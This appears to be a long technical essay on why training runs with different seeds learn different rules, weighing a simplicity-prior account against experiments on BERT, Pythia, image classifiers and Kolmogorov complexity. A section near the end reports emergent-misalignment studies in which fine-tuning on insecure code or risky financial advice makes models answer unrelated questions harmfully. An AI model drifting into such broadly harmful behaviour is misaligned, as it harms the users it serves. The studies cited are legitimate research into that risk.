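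Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that their true accuracy varied much more on sketches than on ordinary photographs. The estimated standard deviation was 0.257 percentage points on sketches and 0.034 on photographs, a 58-fold difference in variance. The differences between runs on sketches were too large to be luck on particular images, but they did not reflect a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. A run's accuracy on sketches explained only 0.1% of the variance in its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects that also differs from the training data.

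### Telling a shifted threshold from a different rule

We can distinguish the possible causes by combining each run's average margin with a second test on similar items and a test on items where a threshold shift has the opposite effect.

| Cause of the variation | Average margins across runs | Advantage on more items of the same kind | Advantage where a shift has the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
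| Independent mistakes | One cluster | Disappears | Disappears |
| Threshold shift | Usually one cluster | Persists | Reverses |
| Basin choice with different rules | Usually two clusters | Persists | Depends on what each rule implies for those items |

A recent experiment on certified robustness shows why the second test set must differ from the first. To certify an image, a program must prove that no change to the image's pixels below a given size would alter the network's answer. This is a threshold score, because a network gets no credit if its answer is safe only up to just below that size.

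Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a network on MNIST and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. But the share of 100 images that could be certified against changes of size 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The average was 81.6% at size 0.006 and 22.3% at size 0.008, so many images must have had limits close to 0.007. A small difference between networks could therefore change the result for many images at once.

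Le and Cao then split the 100 images into halves and found that networks' scores on the two halves had correlations between 0.966 and 0.989 at the three sizes they tested. A network's advantage on one half carried over almost perfectly to the other, although nothing suggests that the networks followed different rules for recognising digits. Persistence across similar items rules out independent luck on each item, but either a threshold shift or a basin choice would produce it.

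The correlations were much lower, from 0.311 to 0.834, on a second dataset in which networks look for frost in images of Mars. At most sizes, the standard deviation of the certified share was only five or six points, and chance variation in a sample of 100 independent images can produce almost five points by itself. So there was little lasting difference between the networks to produce a correlation. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

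A gap between runs is better evidence that they have found different solutions when it persists across several kinds of unfamiliar input. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on networks that judge whether two objects in an image are the same. The runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples. In two configurations, some runs did much worse than the others on all three out-of-distribution test sets. But each configuration had only five runs, and only three runs in total did this badly. In other configurations, a gap appeared on only one or two of the test sets.

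### Hundreds of seeds, two clusters

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on clustering, studying why abilities sometimes appear suddenly as networks grow. They suspected that the odds of learning an ability change gradually with network size, while in each run the network either learns it or does not.

For addition, they trained transformers from 200 seeds at each of many sizes. The training data had numbers of up to 35 digits, with answers written backwards and hints marking the position of each digit. The test used 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Once networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, some runs succeeded and others failed, and at many sizes the scores formed two clusters. As networks grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common score jumped abruptly.

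A counting task with 250 seeds per network size gave a stranger result. The networks were trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested on sequences of 60. One-layer networks were nearly perfect on familiar lengths, but all of them failed on the longer ones. With four layers, widening the networks first lowered the average score and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded. For description length to explain this, the counting rule would have to become longer and then shorter as the network widens, and it is hard to see why it would.

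Zhao and colleagues checked whether the clusters came from marking each answer right or wrong. They took the highest loss on any token, a small unit of text, in each answer and averaged it over the test set. The loss on a token is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability. This score changes smoothly, yet the addition runs still formed two clusters. The clusters were less distinct for counting, where the failed runs were more spread out.

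They also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would cost too much, so they reinitialised its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used 80 reinitialisations for each mixture.

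| Model | MMLU share of the training mix | Result on the MMLU test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Above 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10% | All runs around 25% or higher |

Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce valid answers. At the 10% share, the losses on MMLU also formed more than one cluster. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from the closest one with a single peak. If there were only one cluster, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. The losses on the training text, however, had one smooth peak.

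However, the Qwen runs differed in whether they had relearned a format shown in the training data, not in which of two equally well-fitting rules they had learned. The question-formation runs are closer to the problem of rival rules. In those runs too, the dip test rejected a single cluster when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the withheld questions instead of accuracy. The lowest share of centre-embedded sentences that led many runs to the hierarchical rule was 10%, and at that share some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%.

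Even a smooth loss can make one cluster of runs look like two. In question formation, a run's margin is the log-probability of the right first word minus that of the wrong one, such as "does" and "doesn't". The loss is close to zero for all right answers with large margins, but it can be any size for wrong answers. Suppose the runs' margins follow one bell curve with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 5. Their losses then form a hump around 5 and a spike near zero, made up of roughly the 16% of runs with positive margins. It would be safer to score runs by their margins.

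That leaves some room for a threshold shift, but a shift is less plausible for the six-layer networks because runs that score 0% and runs that score 100% both form familiar questions correctly. This looks more like two rules than one rule with different thresholds. The evidence for two rules is weaker for runs that oscillate between the two scores, as some of Qin and colleagues' runs did.

### Barriers between copies of BERT

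Scores can only suggest that two runs are in different basins. Juneja and colleagues looked for the basins directly, by measuring the loss between the trained networks. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two copies, the points on the straight line between them are

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

with α running from 0 to 1. A rise in the loss along this line is a barrier. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at each tenth of the way on 512 examples from MNLI.

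They started with the five copies that did best and the five that did worst when the shared-words shortcut fails. Lines between copies in the same group had small barriers or none, while lines between the groups tended to have large ones. They then defined the distance between any two of the 100 copies as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. An algorithm that grouped the copies by these distances found one group of 88 and another of 12.

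| Mean accuracy | Group of 88 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The algorithm used only the loss on MNLI, so it could not have sorted the copies by their answers to HANS. Sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises around a trained network, predicted those answers less well than the algorithm's groups did.

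Neither group learned correct English grammar. According to Juneja and colleagues, the smaller group treats a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. The larger group is more sensitive to sentence structure, but this leads it to assume wrongly that a sentence implies any clause it contains. The lawyer's thought about the senators is an example. The smaller group tended to do better on pairs designed to catch that mistake.

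Basin choice explains only part of the range of HANS scores. On pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails, the standard deviation was 11 points within the group of 88 and 3.3 within the group of 12. These figures and the two means imply that the difference between the groups accounts for about 29% of the total variance. The rest lies within the groups, where threshold shifts are a plausible cause. Networks halfway between two members of the smaller group had a lower loss on these pairs than either member, so networks in the same basin can generalise noticeably differently.

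Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the groups along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant. The word "basin" can therefore mislead, because the groups are connected, although a run would have to take a roundabout route from one to the other.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the copies again formed two groups, but the groups' average scores on the out-of-distribution test were almost equal, at 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about grammatical acceptability, one copy out of 48 stood apart, and it generalised better than all the others.

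Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the network the MNLI copies diverge. They joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another, using the ten best and the ten worst copies on the shared-words test. Joining copies from different groups barely lowered MNLI accuracy if the join came early, but lowered it a lot if the join came more than about three quarters of the way through. The copies seem to build similar features in their early layers and use them differently near the end.

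The random weights of the new classifier on top of BERT may be an important source of the noise. Juneja and colleagues tried training this classifier alone before training the rest of the network. This first step is a convex problem, with no separate valleys to fall into, so every run should begin full training from much the same place. The barriers shrank dramatically and the two clear groups disappeared. Reducing the noise at the start therefore led the runs to the same basin, as the noise reply predicts. But the distribution of scores on the shared-words test shifted only slightly, so much of the disagreement in behaviour remained.

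### How strong a preference noise can override

Suppose that training would always pick the rule with the shorter description if noise did not distort the comparison. If noise overrides this preference in some runs, the preference is not much larger than the noise. The calculation is simplest if the noise in the difference between two rules follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. The simpler rule then wins exactly as often as it does for a sampler with β = 1/s, where s sets the size of the noise in bits. A minimiser with this noise is therefore indistinguishable from a sampler, and β = 1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 bits.

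If the two BERT groups represent two rules, a split of 88 to 12 corresponds to an effective gap of 2.9 bits. A defender of the strong simplicity prior can say that the real gap is 100 bits, but then the noise must have a standard deviation of about 91 bits. With that much noise, runs would split almost evenly between any two rules within a few dozen bits of each other. Agreement on other questions, such as the passives that all 100 copies got wrong, would need gaps of several hundred bits. The defender keeps a large difference in description length by accepting a small penalty per bit.

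This version of the reply can be tested. If the noise is as likely to favour one rule as the other, it can make a minority of runs learn the longer rule, but not most of them. A rule that ignores word order looks shorter than one that tracks clauses, yet only 12 of the 100 BERT copies ended up in the group that mostly ignores word order. Either pretraining changed which rule was easier to reach, or description length on paper is the wrong measure.

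The reply also assumes that small noise can decide only close cases, which is doubtful. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else unchanged. After 128 epochs, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. When Kwok and colleagues changed one weight early in training, networks also ended up in separate regions of weight space.

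Training can evidently amplify a tiny disturbance until it has the same effect as a new seed, so the size of the disturbance tells us little about how strongly training favors one outcome over another. A tiny change in a coin's spin can turn heads into tails, but the chance of heads depends on the coin and how people toss it. Similarly, noise can explain why two runs enter different basins, but not why 88 runs enter one and 12 the other. Those shares are training's actual preference between the basins, and they depend on how much of the space of starting weights and data orders leads to each.

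Jordan measured answers to individual images, so the results do not show that changing one weight can switch a network from the linear rule to the hierarchical one. Someone could test this by making the same small change in many question-formation runs. If the altered runs split between the rules in the same proportions as ordinary seeds, the size of the noise would not affect the split. If they nearly always kept the original rule, small noise would matter only near the border between the rules.

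### Longer training and weight decay

More training may not bring back runs that noise has pushed into the wrong basin. Longer training does make ordinary accuracy more consistent between runs. In Jordan's experiments, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy fell from 0.52 points after 4 epochs to 0.033 after 64. But disagreement between networks with different seeds fell less, from about 8.5% of images after short training to 5.19% after 128 epochs.

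A training run that enters the basin of a poorer strategy may not leave it. Juneja and colleagues followed copies of BERT during fine-tuning on a question-matching task. In the group with the poorer strategy, some copies near the edge drifted towards the other group as training continued, which increased agreement. Copies near the centre moved closer to it, so further training entrenched their strategy.

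A standard result from physics suggests why waiting longer might not help. If random motion at temperature T has to carry a run over a barrier of height B, the typical waiting time is proportional to e^(B/T). When the barrier is ten times the temperature, this factor is about 22,000. Halving the temperature raises it to about 490 million. Most training recipes steadily lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the random motion and makes a run less likely to cross the barrier.

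Keeping the learning rate high is not a simple remedy, since the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold when Jordan doubled the rate from its best value. Very long training can also create new disagreement between seeds. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), one network learned modular addition and then, late in a run of 20,000 epochs, fell to 46% accuracy on new sums. One or two of four other seeds collapsed similarly, while the rest kept the ability or recovered it.

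Those networks were trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Weight decay might restore agreement between runs by pulling them steadily towards one solution, strongly enough to outweigh the noise. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for this. It compared the internal representations of image classifiers in 96 pairs of runs, using two similarity measures. With weight decay on the last layers, all 96 pairs agreed on both measures. Without it, 39 pairs agreed on one measure and 45 on the other. Starting those layers from smaller weights, instead of using weight decay, raised these counts to 58 and 79.

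Networks with similar representations can still learn different rules, though, and weight decay has not removed divergence elsewhere. The counting runs of Zhao and colleagues used weight decay and the addition runs did not, yet both sets split into successes and failures. The BERT copies trained on MNLI used a little weight decay and still formed two groups. Networks also don't always need weight decay to find a general rule. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a small network trained on 80% of the possible sums learned modular addition without it.

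These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of weight decay on which rule a network learns. A cleaner test would train several hundred question-formation networks at each of several weight decay strengths, using the same seeds and data at every strength. If noise is overriding a preference for rules that need smaller weights, stronger weight decay should steadily increase the share of networks that learn one of the rules. If early events commit a run to a basin before weight decay has much effect, that share should depend mainly on the strength of weight decay early in training, and increasing it later should change little.

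## When the pretrained network acts as the prior

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, θ₀, rather than random ones. The relevant prior may therefore be P(f | θ₀), the distribution over functions that fine-tuning can reach from θ₀. A rule with a short description may be hard to reach from θ₀, while a longer rule may need only a small change.

When the pretrained network acts as the prior, the relevant description length of a function f is K(f | θ₀), the number of bits needed to specify f to someone who already has the pretrained network θ₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the linear rule for questions takes 40 bits to describe from scratch and the hierarchical rule takes 100, of which 80 describe how to find the main verb. An untrained network should then favour the linear rule by 60 bits. A pretrained network that can already find the main verb needs only 20 more bits for the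 hierarchical rule, compared with 40 for the linear rule, so it should favour the hierarchical rule by 20 bits.

The overall probability of a rule is an average over pretrained networks:

P(f) = Σ P(θ₀) × P(f | θ₀)

Suppose half of all pretrained networks lead to rule A in 99% of fine-tuning runs, and the other half lead to rule B in 99%. Across all runs the rules split evenly, so the gap appears to be zero bits, although it is 6.6 bits for each network. Two runs from the same network would agree 98% of the time, compared with 50% for two runs from independently chosen networks. If the pretrained network acts as the prior, then, runs should agree more often when they share a network.

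### Question formation after pretraining

It also predicts that pretraining can change which rule a network learns from the same ambiguous data. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested this on question formation in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. They used T5 and BART, two transformers pretrained on English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART.

They added a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones. "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" should become "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". A linear rule that moves the second noun to the front gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses" instead. The table shows how often each network moved the right word on the withheld sentences.

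| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network), from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| T5, pretrained | 87% | not tested | 100% |
| BART, pretrained | 96% | not tested | 100% |
| mT5, pretrained | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART, pretrained | 59% | 82% | 80% |

When the networks trained from scratch failed to give the hierarchical answer, they generally gave the linear one. The pretrained networks' much larger size doesn't explain the difference, because versions of them with randomised weights also relied mainly on the linear rules.

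The result fits the reply well, but it is weak evidence about simplicity. A large body of English text presumably includes some questions of the withheld kind, and these fit only the hierarchical rule. The combined data from both stages would then not be ambiguous, and the pretrained network would favour the hierarchical rule because it had been trained on evidence for it. In Bayesian terms, P(f | θ₀) is a posterior from the first stage that serves as the prior for the second.

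### Agreement within and between pretrained networks

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each network five times on each of several tasks. This let them directly compare the agreement between two runs from the same pretrained network with the agreement between two runs from different ones. The fine-tuning seeds differed in both cases.

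| Test | Agreement, same pretrained network | Agreement, different pretrained networks | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% | 34% |
| HANS, pairs where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| RTE, a smaller collection of inference pairs | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

The last column divides the difference in agreement by the disagreement between runs from different networks. Sharing a pretrained network removes about a third of that disagreement on both tests, and the other two thirds arise during fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that sharing a network matters more on HANS, but this holds only in absolute terms, with agreement rising by 6.4 points there and 3.5 on the other test.

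Pretraining mattered more for gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained the networks to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly their choices correlated with the gender balance of occupations. They averaged this correlation over five fine-tuning runs for each pretrained network. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across networks, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretrained network made no difference. Over 25 fine-tuning runs each, one network averaged a correlation of 0.37 and another averaged 0.57.

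D'Amour and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned five pretrained copies of a larger BERT 20 times each on MNLI. They summarised the results with an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretrained networks with the variation among runs from the same network. It is about 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. With n fine-tuning runs per network, the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed is roughly

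(F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

which gives the following shares for n = 20.

| Test | F | Share due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.71 | 3% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% |
| MNLI with added negations | 19.62 | 48% |
| MNLI with spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |

Five pretrained networks are too few to estimate the shares precisely. For HANS, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 67%, and even that interval relies on assumptions that D'Amour and colleagues doubt. Still, the pretraining seed affected results on most of the tests, and the size of its effect seems to have varied by test.

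### Fine-tuning 278 pretrained networks

Yang and Park's 278 six-layer transformers, which differed only in their pretraining seed, are a much larger sample. The training data described an artificial world of 5,175 cities through statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to learn the geometry from seven kinds of statement like this one.

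Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In training, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test combined cities from both groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%. Yang and Park set a threshold of 20.5%, just above the best score among networks that had never seen the two groups related to each other.

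Scores after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park sorted the networks into four tiers, then fine-tuned seven from across the tiers with 14 different data orders each.

| Tier | Score | Pretrained networks | Range over 14 fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 40% or more | 3 | 34–45% |
| Good | 30–40% | 12 | 32–36% |
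| Boundary | 20.5–30% | 47 | 17–35%, 14–31% and 9–31% (three networks) |
| Bad | 20.5% or less | 216 | 5–10% and 7–10% (two networks) |

Only the boundary networks depended much on the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance among the seven networks, but choosing them from all four tiers inflates that figure. Yang and Park therefore picked 43 networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. In this random sample, the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variance.

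A random sample of 43 should contain about 33 bad networks, so part of that 73.6% probably reflects differences among networks that all did poorly. The scores also form a continuous range, which Yang and Park divided into tiers, whereas the scores in question formation form two clusters. So the experiment shows that pretraining largely determines how well a network generalises, but it doesn't show that each network learns one of two distinct rules.

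Pretraining loss predicted these differences poorly. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were good or super. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 8% to 45% and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining.

The reply would be circular if P(f | θ₀) could only be inferred from the results of fine-tuning. Yang and Park partly avoided this by measuring, before any fine-tuning, how well a linear formula could extract the correct angle from a network's internal activity. Of the 27 networks where the formula worked best, seven became good or super, compared with one or two expected by chance. But the correlation between the formula's accuracy and the final score was only 0.32. Summaries of the geometry of a network's internal map predicted the score even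 less well, with correlations of at most 0.16.

### Copying representations and copying behaviour

A network's representation of a city is the pattern of internal activity that the city's name produces. Yang and Park changed these representations directly to test whether they cause the differences in generalisation.

One experiment fed each city's true coordinates into the network's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average out-of-distribution score rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffling the coordinates between cities left the score at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry, not just from each city having a fixed label.

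They also copied representations from a super network, the teacher, into bad ones. On ordinary pretraining text x, they trained the recipient to reduce

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activity after the fifth layer. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's predictions instead.

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
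|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 7% | 7% |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 28% | 27% |

A similar penalty that kept the recipients close to their own representations did not help, so the content of the representation must have mattered. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 networks into a single recipient. Measured with a penalty on changing the representation, the recipient's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of its teachers.

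These results are weaker evidence that the starting weights act as the prior, because the full treatment changed the fine-tuning objective as well as the starting point. When Yang and Park copied the representation first and then fine-tuned without the penalty, recipient A reached 20% but fell back to 13%, and recipient B reached only 10%. The better starting point alone was not enough, because fine-tuning could undo it.

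Pretraining can also make a solution almost unreachable. Yang and Park pretrained some networks without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these networks passed the 20.5% threshold. Adding such statements after pretraining did not help in any of 25 further runs. However, copying a representation from a network trained on both groups together raised the score of one of the networks pretrained without them from 8% to 32%.

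There is also some support for the idea that some rules are closer to θ₀ than others. Across 276 networks, those whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse, with a correlation of −0.40. Nearly all the networks could fit the fine-tuning data well, but penalising changes to the representation stopped many of the bad ones from fitting it at all. The bad networks had apparently been fitting the data by rebuilding their representations.

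### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment in Pythia, a family of small language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) had added pretraining runs to the family, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Yang and Park used the sizes with 160 million and 410 million weights.

The training data contained facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, it also included questions about which country the person lives in. The models were tested on the same question for the other 160, which required combining two facts. Guessing would score 5%.

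After ordinary fine-tuning, scores ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the ten larger ones. These ranges come from one fine-tuning seed per model, so they include some fine-tuning noise.

At the smaller size, the worst model averaged 22% over four fine-tuning seeds. Copying a stronger model's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 40%, compared with 26% when the penalty held the model to its own representation. Copying at layer 2 did no better than that control.

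At the larger size, copying a teacher's representation at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one weak model from 28% to 47–56% and another from 37% to 48–55%. Yang and Park tried 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and penalty strength at these layers, and in 22 of them every run with a copied representation beat every control run.

One of the two teachers scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weakest recipient. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when a penalty limited changes to its representation. A pretrained network can therefore contain a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning does not use, so P(f | θ₀) depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the network.

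### Fine-tuning seeds in larger language models

Few researchers have fine-tuned very large models with many seeds, but research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad rule of behaving harmfully.

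In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds for each. They rated the models' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and measured how much lower the average was after training on insecure code. Two models were significantly worse on both seeds, three on only one seed, and the other seven on neither.

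| Model | Drop in alignment, seed 1 | Drop in alignment, seed 2 | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 2 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 2 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 2 only |

The mixed results in three models may only mean that moderate drops fell on either side of the significance threshold, so they may not show that seeds diverge despite a shared pretrained network. The two seeds differed most for DeepSeek-V3.1, at 1.36 points, yet that model counts as consistent because both drops were large. The seeds did differ in timing. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other.

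In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while training one model on risky financial advice, to look for alternative outcomes. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equal or lower training loss. They also recorded models' internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning, and predictions from that activity explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning. This suggests that the starting network influences the outcome, but different fine-tuning datasets produced different patterns of harm from the same starting model.

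Pretraining data can also affect how far misalignment spreads. In small artificial experiments, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned version of a task. For a hard task, the ratio of misalignment in other domains to misalignment in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that share grew from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, the ratio stayed at roughly 0.3.

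Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining, fine-tuning data and fine-tuning seeds affect 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds for each combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and seeds added only a little variation. But OLMo and T5 differ in design and pretraining data, so they should differ more than two copies of one model pretrained with different seeds.

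Other studies found larger seed effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every tested model more harmful, but in the most extreme case a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs, partly because the answers were randomly sampled. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in RTE accuracy over five seeds, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. These were ordinary test scores, so the variation need not come from rival rules.

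### Divergence from a shared pretrained network

The most obvious difficulty for this reply is that the 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained network, so θ₀ is already fixed in the effective gap of 2.9 bits between their two groups. The original argument still applies with P(f | θ₀) in place of P(f), and its conclusion is that this prior is not sharp for MNLI either.

The MultiBERTs results make it less plausible that this particular BERT happened to be a borderline case, like Yang and Park's boundary networks, as a defender could argue. On HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, two runs from the same pretrained network disagreed on 11.7% of the pairs, on average over 25 networks. Substantial disagreement seems typical of BERT on this test.

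The type of fine-tuning may explain more. BERT's fine-tuning seeds set the new classifier's random weights as well as the order of the examples, whereas Yang and Park's changed only the order. The reinitialised Qwen models also split after some of their layers were replaced with random ones. A seed that changes only the order may have less influence, in which case part of the 73.6% reflects how little the fine-tuning seed controlled in Yang and Park's experiment.

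The task probably matters too. Juneja and colleagues contrast their separate groups of BERT copies with earlier work on image classification by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, who found no barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. A shared pretrained network seems to lead all runs to one basin on some tasks but not others.

### The same problem at the pretraining stage

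Even if θ₀ completely determined the fine-tuned rule, we would still need to explain why pretraining runs produce different θ₀. These runs start from random weights and learn from the same data, so a sharp simplicity prior should make them agree too.

Pretrained copies of the same model can still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested five pretrained copies of BERT, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, which measures whether a model prefers sensible completions of a text and whether it prefers stereotyped ones. The copies' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. The copies differed less in how often they preferred sensible completions, which is closer to what pretraining rewards.

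*PolyPythias* concludes that language modelling is "largely stable" across pretraining seeds, with some exceptions. But Yang and Park found clear differences after fine-tuning in some of the same Pythia models. So pretraining seems to follow the same pattern as fine-tuning, with similar scores on familiar tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

A defender of the sharp prior could also argue that pretraining runs learn nearly the same function but represent it differently inside the network, and that fine-tuning reveals these hidden differences. Yang and Park provide some support for this. When they trained Pythia models to copy a teacher's predictions, the models' predictions came to match the teacher's for 92% to 96% of next words or word fragments, but the models still generalised about as poorly as after ordinary fine-tuning. But the match was incomplete, and the functions could still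 differ on unfamiliar text.

This would allow a sharp prior over functions during pretraining, but the simplicity of the pretrained function would no longer predict how fine-tuning generalises. Two networks could compute the same function, with the same description length, and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data. The defender would need a measure of how easily each rule can be built from a network's existing representations, and the summaries of those representations that Yang and Park tried predicted very little.

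## When simplicity is measured in the wrong terms

Training may strongly favour simple rules even if program length is the wrong measure of simplicity. Runs could then split between two rules that training favours equally, even though their programs differ in length by a hundred bits, and could agree when training strongly favours one of two rules whose programs are equally long.

Measuring simplicity in the wrong terms could lead researchers to miss a near-tie between rival rules, but it does not by itself explain why runs diverge. If they diverge, the rules must still be nearly tied in whatever quantity training favours, unless noise or pretraining accounts for the split.

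### What the invariance theorem leaves open

Let K_U(f) be the length of the shortest program for a function f in language U, and K_V(f) its length in language V. If both are general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that, for every f,

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that runs any program written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of a V program turns it into a U program, so K_U(f) exceeds K_V(f) by at most the interpreter's length. Similarly, an interpreter for U written in V limits how much K_V(f) can exceed K_U(f). The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on f.

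For very long objects, this makes the choice of language almost irrelevant. If c is 10,000 bits and the object is a record of a billion symbols, switching languages changes the length per symbol by at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit. But Sterkenburg points out that this depends on fixing the two languages first. The lengths per symbol then converge as the records get longer. If we fix the object first, we can choose languages that make its two lengths differ by any amount.

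Rival rules are fixed and fairly short, so they belong to the second case. Switching languages can change each rule's length by up to c, and the gap between them by up to 2c. If c is 10,000 bits, a rule that is 20 bits shorter than its rival in one language could be from 20,020 bits shorter to 19,980 bits longer in another. For example, "move the main verb's auxiliary" is a short instruction in a language with a built-in parser for English, but "move the first auxiliary" is much shorter in a language that can only search text from left to right. Both can be general-purpose languages, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

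Sterkenburg doubts some researchers' view that the theorem makes Kolmogorov complexity objective. Every way of assigning description lengths corresponds to a probability distribution, and vice versa, so calling a function simple in some language is the same as calling it probable under some distribution. He also argues that simplicity contributes little to Solomonoff's theory. One can define its predictors as weighted averages over a very broad class of hypotheses, without mentioning short programs, and they are reliable because every hypothesis in the class gets some weight.

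He applies this to the finding by Mingard and colleagues that a network's prior follows Lempel-Ziv complexity. He thinks the finding may be significant but "can only be a starting point", because matching one compression method doesn't reveal a universal simplicity prior. Researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit that particular bias.

### Other measures of simplicity

Program length is one of at least six candidates.

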